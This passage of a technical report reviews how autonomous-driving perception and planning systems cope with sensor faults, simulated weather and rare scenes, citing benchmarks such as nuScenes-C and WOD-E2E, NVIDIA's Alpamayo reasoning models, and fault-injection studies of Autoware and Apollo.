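| No lidar | 66.9 | 0.0 | Zhang and colleagues |

Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate network on cameras alone, and it scored 32.6. The images therefore held enough information for about half the normal score, but the fused network used none of it. The result for the narrowed lidar fits this explanation, since the lidar covered a third of the surroundings and the score fell to just under a third of normal. That is roughly what one would expect if the network found almost nothing outside that sector, despite having six working cameras.

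Losing the cameras did much less harm, but the fused network still depended on them. Without them, it scored lower than BEVFusion's lidar-only version, which scored 64.7 in the occlusion study.

The score falls abruptly from 50.1 to zero as the last tenth of the lidar points is removed. This is probably partly because BEVFusion normally combines ten successive lidar sweeps, so a tenth of the points is still about one full sweep. The percentage of data lost is a poor guide to how serious a fault is, because the pattern of the loss also matters. A lidar with 4 of its 32 beams keeps an eighth of its points, slightly more than after 90% random deletion, but the score is lower because the remaining beams leave wide gaps.

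Wrong data can do more harm than missing data. Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) report in *SB-BEVFusion* that BEVFusion scored an NDS of 70.3 with clean data, 53.6 without cameras, and 42.4 when the cameras and lidar both worked but were badly misaligned. A vehicle that detected such a misalignment might do better to use lidar alone.

### Hiding a sensor during training

The simplest remedy is to hide one sensor at random during training, so that the merging layers learn to work without it. Zhang and colleagues trained BEVFusion with both sensors in half of the examples, only cameras in a quarter and only lidar in a quarter. Its score without lidar rose from 0.0 to 12.1, but its score without cameras fell from 56.2 to 44.1 and its score with both sensors working fell from 66.9 to 56.1. For a car whose sensors work nearly all the time, these losses outweigh the gain.

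Essl and colleagues had much better results. They also trained on a mixture of inputs from both sensors, from lidar alone and from cameras alone, but they averaged the two grids instead of stacking them. If one sensor is missing, the remaining grid goes straight to the later layers, so their input always has the same shape. The score rose from 1.1 to 20.0 without lidar and from 56.4 to 64.5 without cameras. With both sensors working, it rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4.

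Hao and colleagues applied sensor dropout to two networks that draw road maps from cameras and lidar, and tested them on 13 kinds of damage. Dropout increased the share of accuracy that HIMap retained from 67.7% to 77.3%, but increased MapTR's only from 69.5% to 70.0%. It also made both networks more vulnerable to spatial misalignment between the sensors.

These differences suggest that dropout works only if the network has a usable path for each sensor and enough training to develop it. The clean score fell sharply in Zhang and colleagues' test, perhaps because their training was too short for the harder task. How often each sensor is hidden during training also matters. Their improved network scored 34.8 without cameras when they had never hidden the cameras in training, compared with 63.6 when they had hidden each sensor equally often.

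### Routing by sensor reliability

That improved network uses an add-on called Grace-BEV, which turns camera images into a grid in two ways. One uses lidar measurements to place image features at the right distance, and the other uses the images alone. A small router computes a number α between 0 and 1 from the lidar features. The combined camera grid is α times the lidar-guided version plus (1 − α) times the camera-only version. A gate then adjusts how much each part of the camera and lidar grids contributes to the final result.

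Training has three phases. The first trains the camera-only path. The second trains the router and gate to combine the paths, which stay fixed, while sensors drop out at random. The third trains all parts together. Training everything together from the start produced a clean score of only 41.6.

| Network | Clean | No lidar | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion with sensor dropout only | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
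| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD, a different network of the same name | 68.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| GraphBEV | 68.9 | 0.0 | 59.2 |
| GraphBEV with Grace-BEV | 69.3 | 34.2 | 64.2 |
| MEFormer, an existing robust network | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

Without lidar, the repaired BEVFusion scores almost the same as the camera-only network's 32.6. The repair lets it work from cameras alone but cannot replace the lidar's distance measurements. MEFormer does better without lidar, though it has about twice as many parameters.

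Grace-BEV also helps with partial faults. It raises BEVFusion's score from 20.2 to 41.1 when the lidar is limited to 120°, and from 41.2 to 46.9 when the lidar has only four beams. In the most severe simulated weather of nuScenes-C, it raises the score from 50.0 to 55.4 in fog and from 37.4 to 44.0 in rain. In snow, the score rises only from 0.5 to 2.5, which is still too low to be useful. The simulated snow obscures the images and fills the lidar data with false points, so neither path gets much usable data.

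When lidar is missing, most of the benefit comes from having an independent camera path. The network scores 31.6 when forced to process images only through that path, and the router adds just 1.2 points. Forcing images through the lidar-guided path instead gives 0.0, which suggests that the original collapse came partly from placing image features using lidar distances that no longer existed. The router helps more across five different faults, averaging 48.9, compared with 39.1 for always using the camera-only path and 45.1 for a simple rule based on the density of lidar points.

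The TrustGate router does not measure reliability directly, despite its name. Its average α fell only from 0.81 to 0.49 when the lidar disappeared completely, and Zhang and colleagues caution that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's condition. A vehicle therefore could not safely use α to decide when to stop.

Estimating a camera's condition from its images is also hard. In *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) applied 12 camera faults at five severities to ten short clips from drives in Michigan, producing 600 damaged clips. Aher then tested a network that predicts a health index from 0 to 1, but DRIVE-C does not include detection scores from before and after the damage. The network's predictions correlated only weakly with the index calculated from the known fault settings (r = 0.34), and averaged 0.38 for clean clips and 0.28 for damaged ones. It tracked underexposure well (r = 0.77) but failed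 on sensor noise (r = −0.16). Ten clips are too few to show how well such monitors can work, but the result is consistent with the trouble Tesla's software had detecting poor camera visibility.

### Repairing features before fusion

If a degraded sensor still delivers data, that data may be repairable. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, insert small modules into an existing network just before it merges camera and lidar features. Each module adds a correction to the features, which starts at zero so that the network initially behaves exactly as before. Training on damaged data then adjusts only the modules, to reduce errors in the final detections. In use, the modules need no information about which fault has occurred.

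The researchers tested this on Focals Conv-F, a network that detects cars, using the KITTI-C benchmark. They also tested it on MoME, a network already designed to handle sensor failures.

| Network | Fault | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focals Conv-F | None | 85.9 | 86.0 |
| Focals Conv-F | Average of 20 kinds of damage | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| Focals Conv-F | Snow | 34.6 | 54.7 |
| Focals Conv-F | Fog | 45.1 | 60.3 |
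| MoME | None | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| MoME | Lidar covering only 120° | 48.2 | 50.5 |
| MoME | No lidar | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| MoME | No cameras | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| MoME | Interference between lidars | 10.8 | 16.3 |

The modules produce large gains in simulated snow and fog but none when a sensor is missing. This is expected, because they can correct damaged sensor data but have nothing to correct when the data is missing. The modules were trained on simulated damage, some of which probably resembled the test, so the 20-point gain in simulated snow may be smaller in real snow.

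MoME scores 42.4 points when the lidar is not working but only 10.8 when the lidar works and picks up pulses from other lidars. A model that performs well without a sensor may therefore still perform poorly when that sensor gives misleading data.

Thai and colleagues also report relative corruption error, the percentage of accuracy lost when the input is corrupted. For MoME on nuScenes-C, it fell from 12.6% to 10.5%. They warn that a lower clean score by itself reduces this figure, as happened here. If the clean score had stayed at 71.2, the error would have been 11.2%, so about a third of the apparent improvement comes from the network getting slightly worse in good conditions.

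Any single percentage needs the same caution. For *Occluded nuScenes*, Kumar and colleagues report that BEVFusion's score fell from 56.6 to 48.6. On a measure of overlap, SimpleBEV, which marks the area that vehicles occupy, fell from 47.4 to 34.3, and BEVCar, which marks parts of the road, fell from 70.9 to 60.1. But their results table does not specify which fault or severity produced each drop, so it cannot show which network is most robust.

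### Seeing a stop sign in time

A more practical test is whether a detector finds an object early enough for the car to stop. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran this test in a simulator for *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. A car drove towards a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h) while five general-purpose camera detectors tried to detect it. The researchers required the detectors' average confidence to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road.

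One study tested 972 combinations of cloud, rain, fog, sun position and obstruction, then 1,056 harsher ones. Many runs passed. Of the weather settings, fog and a low sun had the greatest effect. The study describes some cases in detail, including one from a real car.

| Conditions | Average confidence at stopping distance | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, sign fully visible | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
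| Clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 14 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heaviest rain, fog, low sun, tree partly hiding the sign | 0.70 | Briefly at 19.6 m, lastingly at about 8 m |
| Real car at 25 mph, person partly hiding the sign | 0 (at 19 m) | 13 m |

In the ambulance cases, the obstruction caused most of the delay in detection, and adding rain or darkness delayed it by only another metre or two. The real car's stopping distance was 19 m, and a human stayed in control. Under NIST's assumptions of a one-second reaction and a dry road, a car that first reacted at 13 m would pass the sign at about 22 mph.

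The rain results are more favourable than they should be, because the researchers judged every run by the dry-road distance. Their own formula gives about 51 m for wet asphalt, so a detector could pass in the rain and still leave the car far too little room to stop. In some respects, though, the test was harder than actual driving, because the detectors had no lidar, no map showing the sign and no tracking from one image to the next. In a second real test at 10 mph, average confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m and then recovered. Tracking software could follow the sign through such a drop if, unlike Uber's software in Tempe, it kept an object's history.

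### Simulated weather and real sensors

Deleting lidar points at random imitates fog poorly because it removes the same fraction of points from near and distant objects. Real fog weakens distant echoes far more than near ones and adds false echoes close to the sensor. A network that performs well with 90% of points deleted at random may therefore miss a car 50 m away in fog. *FogDrive* uses a lidar simulator that reproduces both the weakened and the false echoes.

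Researchers disagree about whether to alter radar data when simulating bad weather. *Occluded nuScenes* shifts radar points randomly to imitate heavy rain and fog. *FogDrive* leaves radar data unchanged, on the grounds that fog hardly affects radar and that simulating it would add an error that does not occur in reality. *FogDrive*'s reasoning is more convincing for fog. Heavy rain does affect radar, but in outdoor trials Smith and colleagues found that it mainly weakens the return signal, an effect that random shifts do not reproduce.

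Tests with real water avoid such guesses, but realistic rain is hard to produce. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025) comes from an outdoor track in Germany where sprinklers rained on two types of lidar, a radar, an ordinary camera and a thermal camera. Instruments recorded the rain's intensity and droplet sizes, as well as wind and visibility. Intensity alone does not fully describe rain, because the same 25 mm an hour can fall as many small drops or fewer large ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) reports that the rain in test facilities can differ from the nominal setting, and that lidar results at different intensities show inconsistent trends. A label such as "heavy rain" is therefore not enough to compare one test with another, whether real or simulated.

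Physical tests show how a sensor responds, but they cover few scenes, usually with a handful of targets. Corruption benchmarks add artificial damage to thousands of scenes. The two are most useful together, when track measurements set the strength of the simulated weather. Lee's trials came close to this because they measured both the fog and the distance at which a detector found a car. Vassilev and colleagues' two drives with a real car support their simulations less strongly, because the drives reproduced late and unstable detection behind an obstruction but did not test fog or rain.

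### From detection scores to crashes

A ten-point fall in mAP does not correspond to any particular increase in crashes, because the score gives a parked car behind the vehicle the same weight as one stalled ahead of it. A detection 3 m to the side of the real car also counts as correct at the 4 m threshold, although it may place the car in the wrong lane.

The score also treats each labelled moment separately. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of objects at any moment. If the first detector's errors are independent from moment to moment, it will miss a given car four times in a row, over about two seconds, only once in 10,000 cases. The second detector misses the same 10% of objects throughout, which is far more dangerous, yet the two could have identical scores.

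Perception benchmarks also don't measure how the vehicle responds to a fault, which requires tests of actual or simulated driving. With the reaction time and braking used earlier for the stalled car, slowing from 25 to 10 m/s reduces the stopping distance from 65 m to about 13 m. A vehicle whose detection score falls sharply when its lidar fails may therefore be safer than one that loses a few points in fog, if the first detects the failure and slows down while the second continues at full speed.

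## Tests on unfamiliar objects and situations

Some novel events involve an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress in the lane, a deer, or an overturned truck showing its underside. Others combine familiar objects in an unfamiliar way, as when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The software may detect the officer and the light correctly and still stop, because a red light means stop in nearly all its training data.

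Unfamiliar situations are probably harder for self-driving vehicles than unfamiliar objects. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that general vision software handles odd sights fairly well, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He finds cases that require reasoning about human behaviour more difficult.

### Objects outside the detector's classes

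Many detectors choose from a fixed list of classes. During training, they learn to treat everything outside the labelled boxes as background. If a training image shows a mattress on the road and no class covers mattresses, the detector learns to ignore it. When the vehicle later encounters a mattress, the detector may return nothing or assign it to one of the listed classes. A wrong label can lead to a wrong prediction of movement, as it did in Tempe.

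One remedy is to detect occupied space without identifying what fills it. The software divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates whether each contains something solid, and the planner avoids the filled cells. This works very well for an overturned truck but less well for low debris, because a lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart leaves 35 cm gaps at 100 m, and a small box can fit in one. This method also can't distinguish an empty bag from a concrete block of the same size.

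Another remedy is to score how unlike the training data an input is, and to slow down or ask for help when the score is high. The simplest score uses the detector's own output. For each class k, the network produces a raw number z_k, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

The novelty score is 1 minus the largest probability. Some invented numbers for a detector with three classes show how it can go wrong.

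| Object | Raw numbers (car, pedestrian, cyclist) | Probability of "car" | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 8, 3, 2 | 0.991 | 0.009 |
| Car half hidden by fog | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.335 |
| Mattress | −2, −7, −8 | 0.991 | 0.009 |

The mattress matches none of the classes, so all its raw scores are low. But softmax depends only on the differences between scores, which are the same as for the ordinary car. The detector therefore classifies the mattress as a car with 99% confidence, while the car in fog sets off the alarm even though it is a familiar object.

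A score that keeps the overall level, such as the logarithm of Σ e^(z_j), would separate the mattress (−2.0) from the ordinary car (8.0). But ordinary training doesn't ensure that unknown objects produce low numbers, and a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van might produce high ones. No score for single objects would flag the police officer, since people and traffic lights are both familiar. Testing that case requires whole scenes and someone to judge how a vehicle should drive through them.

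### Waymo's long-tail scenes

Engineers call the many kinds of rare driving situations the long tail. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 long-tail segments from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long. Each segment includes video from eight cameras, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, but no lidar or radar data.

The researchers sorted scenes into 11 categories, mostly by rules. Some rules pick out strange objects and road conditions, such as animals, large boxes and flooded roads, and others pick out situations, such as people in uniform directing traffic or a cyclist losing control. The researchers also used Google's Gemini model to search for particular rare objects. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the automated search selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total.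 The rules work on labels from Waymo's perception software, so the search could easily miss objects that the software missed.

To rate a planned path, the benchmark compares it with paths that people have judged. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for a critical moment, and raters pick three and mark them out of 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. A planner's path then earns, for each of the three,

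score = s × 0.1^max(r − 1, 0)

where s is the raters' mark and r is the path's distance from the rated one, divided by a tolerance. The distance counts separately along the road and sideways, and the larger ratio applies. At 40 km/h or more, the tolerances are 4 m along the road and 1 m sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m after five. The benchmark takes the best of the three results at each time, averages the two times, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

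A path that is 1.5 m to the side of a perfect one after three seconds scores only 3.2 for that moment. But if the perfect path stops in front of the police officer, a path that ends 7 m further on after five seconds can still get full marks, even if the officer is standing within those 7 m.

The choice of frame also makes the test easier. Raters look for the earliest frame in which the event is visible, but they must choose one where the recorded car has already begun to react. Planners receive the car's recent speed and acceleration, so their input contains a hint that something is wrong. The test therefore measures how well a planner chooses a response more than how well it detects that one is needed.

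*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the highest published score on the hidden test set, achieved with an adapted NVIDIA model. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) came close with a small planner that has no language model.

| Planner | Language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine, the best of the 2025 entries that Xu and colleagues describe | Yes | 7.986 |
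| RAP (two models combined) | No | 8.043 |
| DriveMA | Yes | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | No | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, as adapted by Seo and Joa | Yes | 8.135 |

GGDriver also has no object classes. It proposes 64 paths, projects a corridor 3 m wide along each one into the camera images, and ranks the paths using the full-resolution image within each corridor. It could in principle brake for an object that fits no standard category, provided its training included something similar. The planner it builds on scored 7.783 when the same researchers tested it, so examining the image along each path in detail seems to help a good deal.

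The best score has risen by only 0.15 since 2025, and an average of 8.1 is hard to interpret. Raters regard 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. A planner could average 8.1 by scoring 9 in 82% of scenes and 4, the lowest possible score, in the other 18%, where its path would be unsafe or infeasible.

### Models that reason in words

A language model trained on text and pictures about much more than driving might recognise a scene that no driving log contains. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models build on this idea. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a vision network converts camera images into numerical tokens. A language model then writes a short explanation, for instance that the car is moving right to avoid construction barriers. Finally, another network uses both the images and the explanation to generate a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

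On a set of challenging scenes, the model's path was on average 0.868 m from the one the recorded driver took, compared with 0.994 m for a model of the same size trained to output only paths. This error was 12% lower, compared with a 5% reduction on the easier test set. These results count only the best of six proposed paths, selected using the driver's actual path, but a car has to choose one path without that information.

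NVIDIA also tested the model in 75 difficult scenarios in a simulator that reconstructs real streets. The model left the road in 11% of them (plus or minus 2 points), compared with 17% (plus or minus 3) without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a 25% reduction according to the abstract, but the margins of error are 2 and 3 points. The distance driven between incidents that were the model's fault hardly changed.

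Generating the explanation brought the total processing time to 99 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor, compared with 29 without reasoning. At 25 m/s, a car travels 1.75 m in the extra 70 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 12.5 m allowed for reaction in the earlier example of the stalled car. Computers in cars are slower. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduces a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, which writes an explanation only when needed. An AI-generated summary accompanying that post gives a total delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds on NVIDIA's in-car computer, during which a car at the same speed would travel 4 to 5 m.

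A more serious problem is that the path may not follow the explanation. When NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 with a reward only for good explanations, the explanations' average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share of paths that matched them fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement between path and explanation raised that share to 85%.

Later versions still have this problem. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) examined 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in reconstructed real scenes. They judged 50 of the explanations unreliable, 43 of them because they cited something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was really in the next lane. Explanations for following another car were reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42. The path contradicted or departed from 26 of the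 100 reliable explanations, so the explanation was reliable and the path matched it in only about half the sample. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the rate in everyday driving could be much better.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested whether Alpamayo's explanations affect its driving. They used a simulator with computer-drawn streets, which look unlike the real video that Alpamayo learned from. On an empty road, they replaced the model's explanation with text reporting a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated vehicle had travelled 20 m less than in matching runs. On a suburban route without traffic, Alpamayo's own explanations mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers substituted an instruction to accelerate, it finished all four. They caution that the unfamiliar graphics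 probably weakened the model's vision and so exaggerated the text's influence.

Another model, ORION, wrote explanations that agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did. But shuffling the words of one explanation didn't change how much it slowed the car, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed the car nearly twice as much. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its decision.

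Seo and Joa measured how much the reasoning contributes in Alpamayo 1.5. The network that produces the path works in ten steps. At each step, they calculated the result with and without the reasoning and blended the two, using either a fixed weight or one set by a small added network. They then tested the model's driving in 300 simulated scenes.

| Influence of the explanation | Scenes passed | At-fault collisions |
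|---|---|---|
| None | 243 | 21 |
| Half | 254 | 10 |
| Full (the original model) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

Reasoning seems to help, and helps more when the model relies on it selectively. However, the model succeeded in only nine more scenes with full reasoning than with none, with one run of each. The comparison may also overstate the benefit, because the model learned to drive with explanations and might have driven better without them if it had been trained that way.

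### More data or a separate safeguard

Developers disagree about whether more data and larger models will eventually be enough to handle rare cases, or whether a vehicle needs a separate safeguard for situations its main model handles badly.

NVIDIA's experiments offer some of the best evidence that larger models and more training data help. Enlarging the language model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters cut the error in Alpamayo-R1's paths by 11%, and increasing the training data from 100,000 to 2 million video segments cut it by 14%. General-purpose models also do well at interpreting rare scenes. NVIDIA reports that on its own test of such reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502, while NVIDIA's largest driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, scored 0.433.

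Extra data brought diminishing returns in the same experiments. Most of the benefit came by 500,000 segments, and the next fourfold increase reduced the error by less than 1%, from 0.880 m to 0.874 m. NVIDIA kept the amount of training fixed, which may have limited the gain from the largest dataset. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the previous generation. On 1,434 challenging scenes, its error was 0.911 m, compared with 0.916 m for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The simulator score rose from 1.37 (±0.10) to 1.50 (±0.13).

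Olson compares the attempt to gather every rare case to collecting Pokémon, and says it fails because there are so many of them. A rough calculation supports him. If there were a million kinds of strange scene, each occurring once per billion miles, a fleet would meet one about every 1,000 miles. After 271 million miles, the distance in Waymo's latest safety comparison, it would have met only 24% of the kinds. Much of the driving data that companies collect is also of little use. Laura Major, who runs the robotaxi company Motional, said that less than 1% of its fleet's data was useful.

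The main dispute is over the calculation's assumption that every kind is separate. A model that has learned to avoid a falling ladder may also avoid a falling mattress. Olson himself thinks the answer is better reasoning, which lets a 16-year-old with a few hours of lessons handle unfamiliar scenes. If models generalise like that, they need far fewer examples.

However, Alpamayo reported obstacles that did not exist when the streets looked unfamiliar, which is when good reasoning matters most. Waymo's 2025 search rules already listed flooded roads and construction closures, yet its cars drove into both in 2026. Waymo knew about these kinds of events and had recordings of them, but that evidently did not guarantee that its deployed software could handle them.

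Yu and colleagues describe several separate safeguards. Some enforce fixed rules about safe distances, while others compare the planned path with the predicted movement of nearby road users and switch to a simpler fallback system if the two conflict. They also propose a check that flags a path that departs from the model's explanation. Among the 100 cases with reliable explanations, 27% of the paths that departed from the explanation were unsafe, compared with 3% of those that followed it. The check raises many false alarms, and it cannot detect an unsafe path that matches the explanation.

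The case for a separate safeguard is strongest for unknown objects, because a rule against driving into occupied space covers most of them even if the car can't recognize them. A distance rule can also keep the car from hitting the police officer at the red light, but it can't make the car obey the officer's wave. That requires a better model or a remote human operator, and operators may not keep up when hundreds of cars need help at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

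### Published scenes and recorded traffic

Rare scenes stop being novel once researchers publish them and teams can train on similar ones. Waymo hides the ratings for its test scenes, and some of the test cities are not in the training set, but the 11 scene categories are public and 2,037 similar scenes are available for training. Teams can also train directly for the score, as Poutine's developers did by using it as a reward and Sun and colleagues did by training GGDriver's ranking network to predict it. Some of the improvement since 2025 may therefore come from learning raters' preferences, which is useful but does not prepare a car for events outside those categories.

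Recorded scenes also don't react to what the vehicle does. NVIDIA points out that if a planner changes lanes, a car in the next lane may continue along its recorded path instead of making room or braking. A recorded police officer will not wave again at a car that hesitates. Xu and colleagues accepted this limit because simulating camera images realistically takes too much computing power.

Comparing a model's planned paths with recorded ones can give a different result from testing it in a simulator, where each action affects what the model sees next. When Seo and Joa removed Alpamayo's explanations, its planned paths moved slightly closer to the recorded ones, reducing their measure of error by 3.3%. In the simulator, the same change raised at-fault collisions from 13 to 21.

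Even there, other road users may not react to the car. In the tests of Alpamayo-R1, vehicles and pedestrians followed their recorded paths, and NVIDIA excluded incidents in which the car had strayed more than 4 m from its own recorded path, because the images became unreliable. A wide swerve around debris could exceed that limit. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* announces simulated traffic that responds to the car, along with a public contest that measures how long a model can drive without causing an incident. But such traffic imitates recorded drivers, so it is probably least realistic around events that few recordings contain.

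## Simulated driving with injected faults and rare events

A simulator allows closed-loop tests, in which the driving system's actions change what it senses next. Researchers use these tests to trace a sensor fault through to a collision, which they can't do with recorded drives. They usually do this by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors into a running system.

### How a fault-injection experiment works

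Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, connected two open-source programs, the simulator CARLA and the driving software Autoware. CARLA simulates a town, its traffic and the vehicle's sensors, and Autoware uses the sensor data to steer and brake. Matos altered the data on its way from CARLA to Autoware to imitate a faulty sensor.

Each run had one fault, in the lidar, the satellite receiver or one of the inertial sensor's three outputs (rotation rate from a gyroscope, acceleration and orientation). The sensor either stopped sending data or sent severely noisy data. For the lidar, severe noise meant moving every point by 2 to 10% of its distance, or 1 to 5 m for a point 50 m away. The fault began when the vehicle reached one of five places on a fixed route, such as a stop sign or a pedestrian crossing, and lasted until the end of the run. Matos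 recorded whether the vehicle collided, left its lane, failed to arrive within three minutes or arrived normally. There were 50 runs, one for each combination of faulty sensor or output, fault type and starting place.

Matos also made 25 runs with only the ordinary noise of healthy sensors, and the vehicle arrived normally in all of them. Without such a comparison, a collision is weak evidence that a sensor fault caused it, because driving software sometimes crashes the vehicle in simulators even with healthy sensors.

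*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes a similar comparison in CARLA, with 2,700 runs and about 80 hours of simulated driving. The same 50 vehicles and 30 pedestrians started from the same places in every run. In the runs with faults, a program altered each camera image before the driving network received it. A run succeeded if the car reached its destination in time. Since a car can hit someone and still arrive in time, collisions need to be counted as well.

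### Why most random faults do no harm

AVFI (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) was an early tool of this kind. It could corrupt sensor data, flip bits in hardware, delay messages or add noise to a neural network's weights. The researchers tested it on a network that drove from a single front camera. Traffic violations per kilometre rose sharply when they delayed the network's commands by up to 30 frames, or two seconds. At 25 m/s, a car travels 50 m in that time.

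In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019), the same group then used a tool called DriveFI to test two industrial systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They report that none of 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks endangered the simulated car. Of 2,400 faults in the graphics processor, 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and the car recovered every time. Another 7.35% crashed or froze the software. The researchers did not count these crashes and freezes as hazards because they expected a backup computer to take over, so their result depends partly on a backup they did not test.

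Most of the other faults did no harm because they were brief. New sensor data arrived several times a second and replaced the wrong value. Filters that combine successive measurements and smooth the commands also diluted it. And at most moments a car has room for a small mistake. The researchers expressed this room as

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is its stopping distance. In one simulated motorway scene at 33.5 m/s (121 km/h), another car changed lanes and cut δ from 20 m to 2 m. A fault then raised the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6 of its maximum, and the car could no longer stop in time. The same fault a few seconds earlier would probably have done nothing.

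DriveFI searched for such moments by predicting whether a given fault would push δ below zero. Its predictions came from a statistical model of how each value in the software affects the others. Testing all 98,400 candidate faults, at nine minutes each, would have taken 615 days. The model picked out 561 in less than four hours. When the researchers injected these, 460 caused a hazard, usually a collision with a pedestrian. All 460 fell within 68 of the 7,200 moments in the simulated drives, fewer than 1%.

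Longer faults were more dangerous. In one run, the throttle stayed at its maximum for 30 frames, about four seconds, and the car no longer had enough room to stop. Faults such as a dirty lens or a dead lidar last much longer, so smoothing offers little protection against them.

### Silent and noisy sensors in Autoware

Matos's faults lasted until the end of the run, and their effects varied greatly by sensor.

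| Sensor output | Silent (5 runs) | Severe noise (5 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 5 collisions | 5 failures to arrive in time, no collisions |
| Gyroscope | 5 normal arrivals | 3 collisions, 1 lane departure, 1 failure to arrive in time |
| Acceleration | 5 normal arrivals | 5 normal arrivals |
| Orientation | 5 normal arrivals | 5 normal arrivals |
| Satellite position | 5 normal arrivals | 5 normal arrivals |

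The car kept driving until it hit something when its lidar stopped sending data, but it stopped when the lidar data were noisy. One might expect the reverse, because missing data should be easier to recognise as a fault than noisy data. A timer, for example, could stop the car if no data arrived for half a second.

Wrong gyroscope data did more harm than missing gyroscope data, as in some of the perception benchmarks. Matos repeated the noisy-gyroscope test 25 times and got 15 collisions, 6 lane departures and 4 failures to arrive. The satellite faults did no harm, even with position errors of about 20 m, because Autoware located the car mainly by matching lidar points to a map. Matos cautions that satellite positioning may matter more on open highways with few features to match.

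The camera was off in all these runs because Autoware's traffic-light recognition did not work properly. That left the lidar as the only sensor that could detect obstacles, so the five collisions show what happens when a car loses its only obstacle sensor and has no working response. Most robotaxis have several sensors that cover the road ahead.

### Camera and lidar faults in Apollo

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version of Apollo that used both cameras and lidar. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, and tried each in 100 simulated scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections. They repeated the experiment ten times.

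The researchers first ran Apollo through each scenario without a fault, and continued only if it drove without a violation. They then searched for harmful settings of the fault, such as the size and position of a patch on the lens. The search kept the settings that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from its fault-free path, and recombined them to make new ones. The researchers counted a scenario as a failure for Apollo if more than five settings caused a violation.

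| Fault | Scenarios with violations, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Camera: mist on the lens | 0.2 |
| Camera: tilted | 0.6 |
| Camera: dust on the lens | 1.8 |
| Camera: wrong white balance | 9.4 |
| Camera: raindrops on the lens | 10.2 |
| Camera: overexposure | 28.1 |
| Camera: broken lens | 34.2 |
| Lidar: noise from faulty circuits | 51.0 |
| Lidar: lost beams | 60.8 |
| Lidar: strong light | 65.7 |
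| Lidar: rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Lidar: tilted | 95.0 |

A violation in these figures could be a collision, blocking another road user, speeding, running a red light or failing to reach the destination, so the figures are not collision rates. Because the researchers searched for the worst settings, the figures show a fault's possible effects more than its usual ones. The researchers found fewer violations when they picked settings at random.

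Even so, tilting the lidar caused violations in nearly every scenario, while tilting the camera caused almost none. Apollo relies on lidar to locate obstacles and uses the camera mostly to identify them. It also processes data from the two sensors in separate networks before combining the results, which probably helps contain camera errors.

The white-balance fault instead made Apollo misread traffic lights. A reddish tint made it mistake green lights for red and stop at the intersection, while a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green and drive through. Lidar could not correct either error because it does not measure colour.

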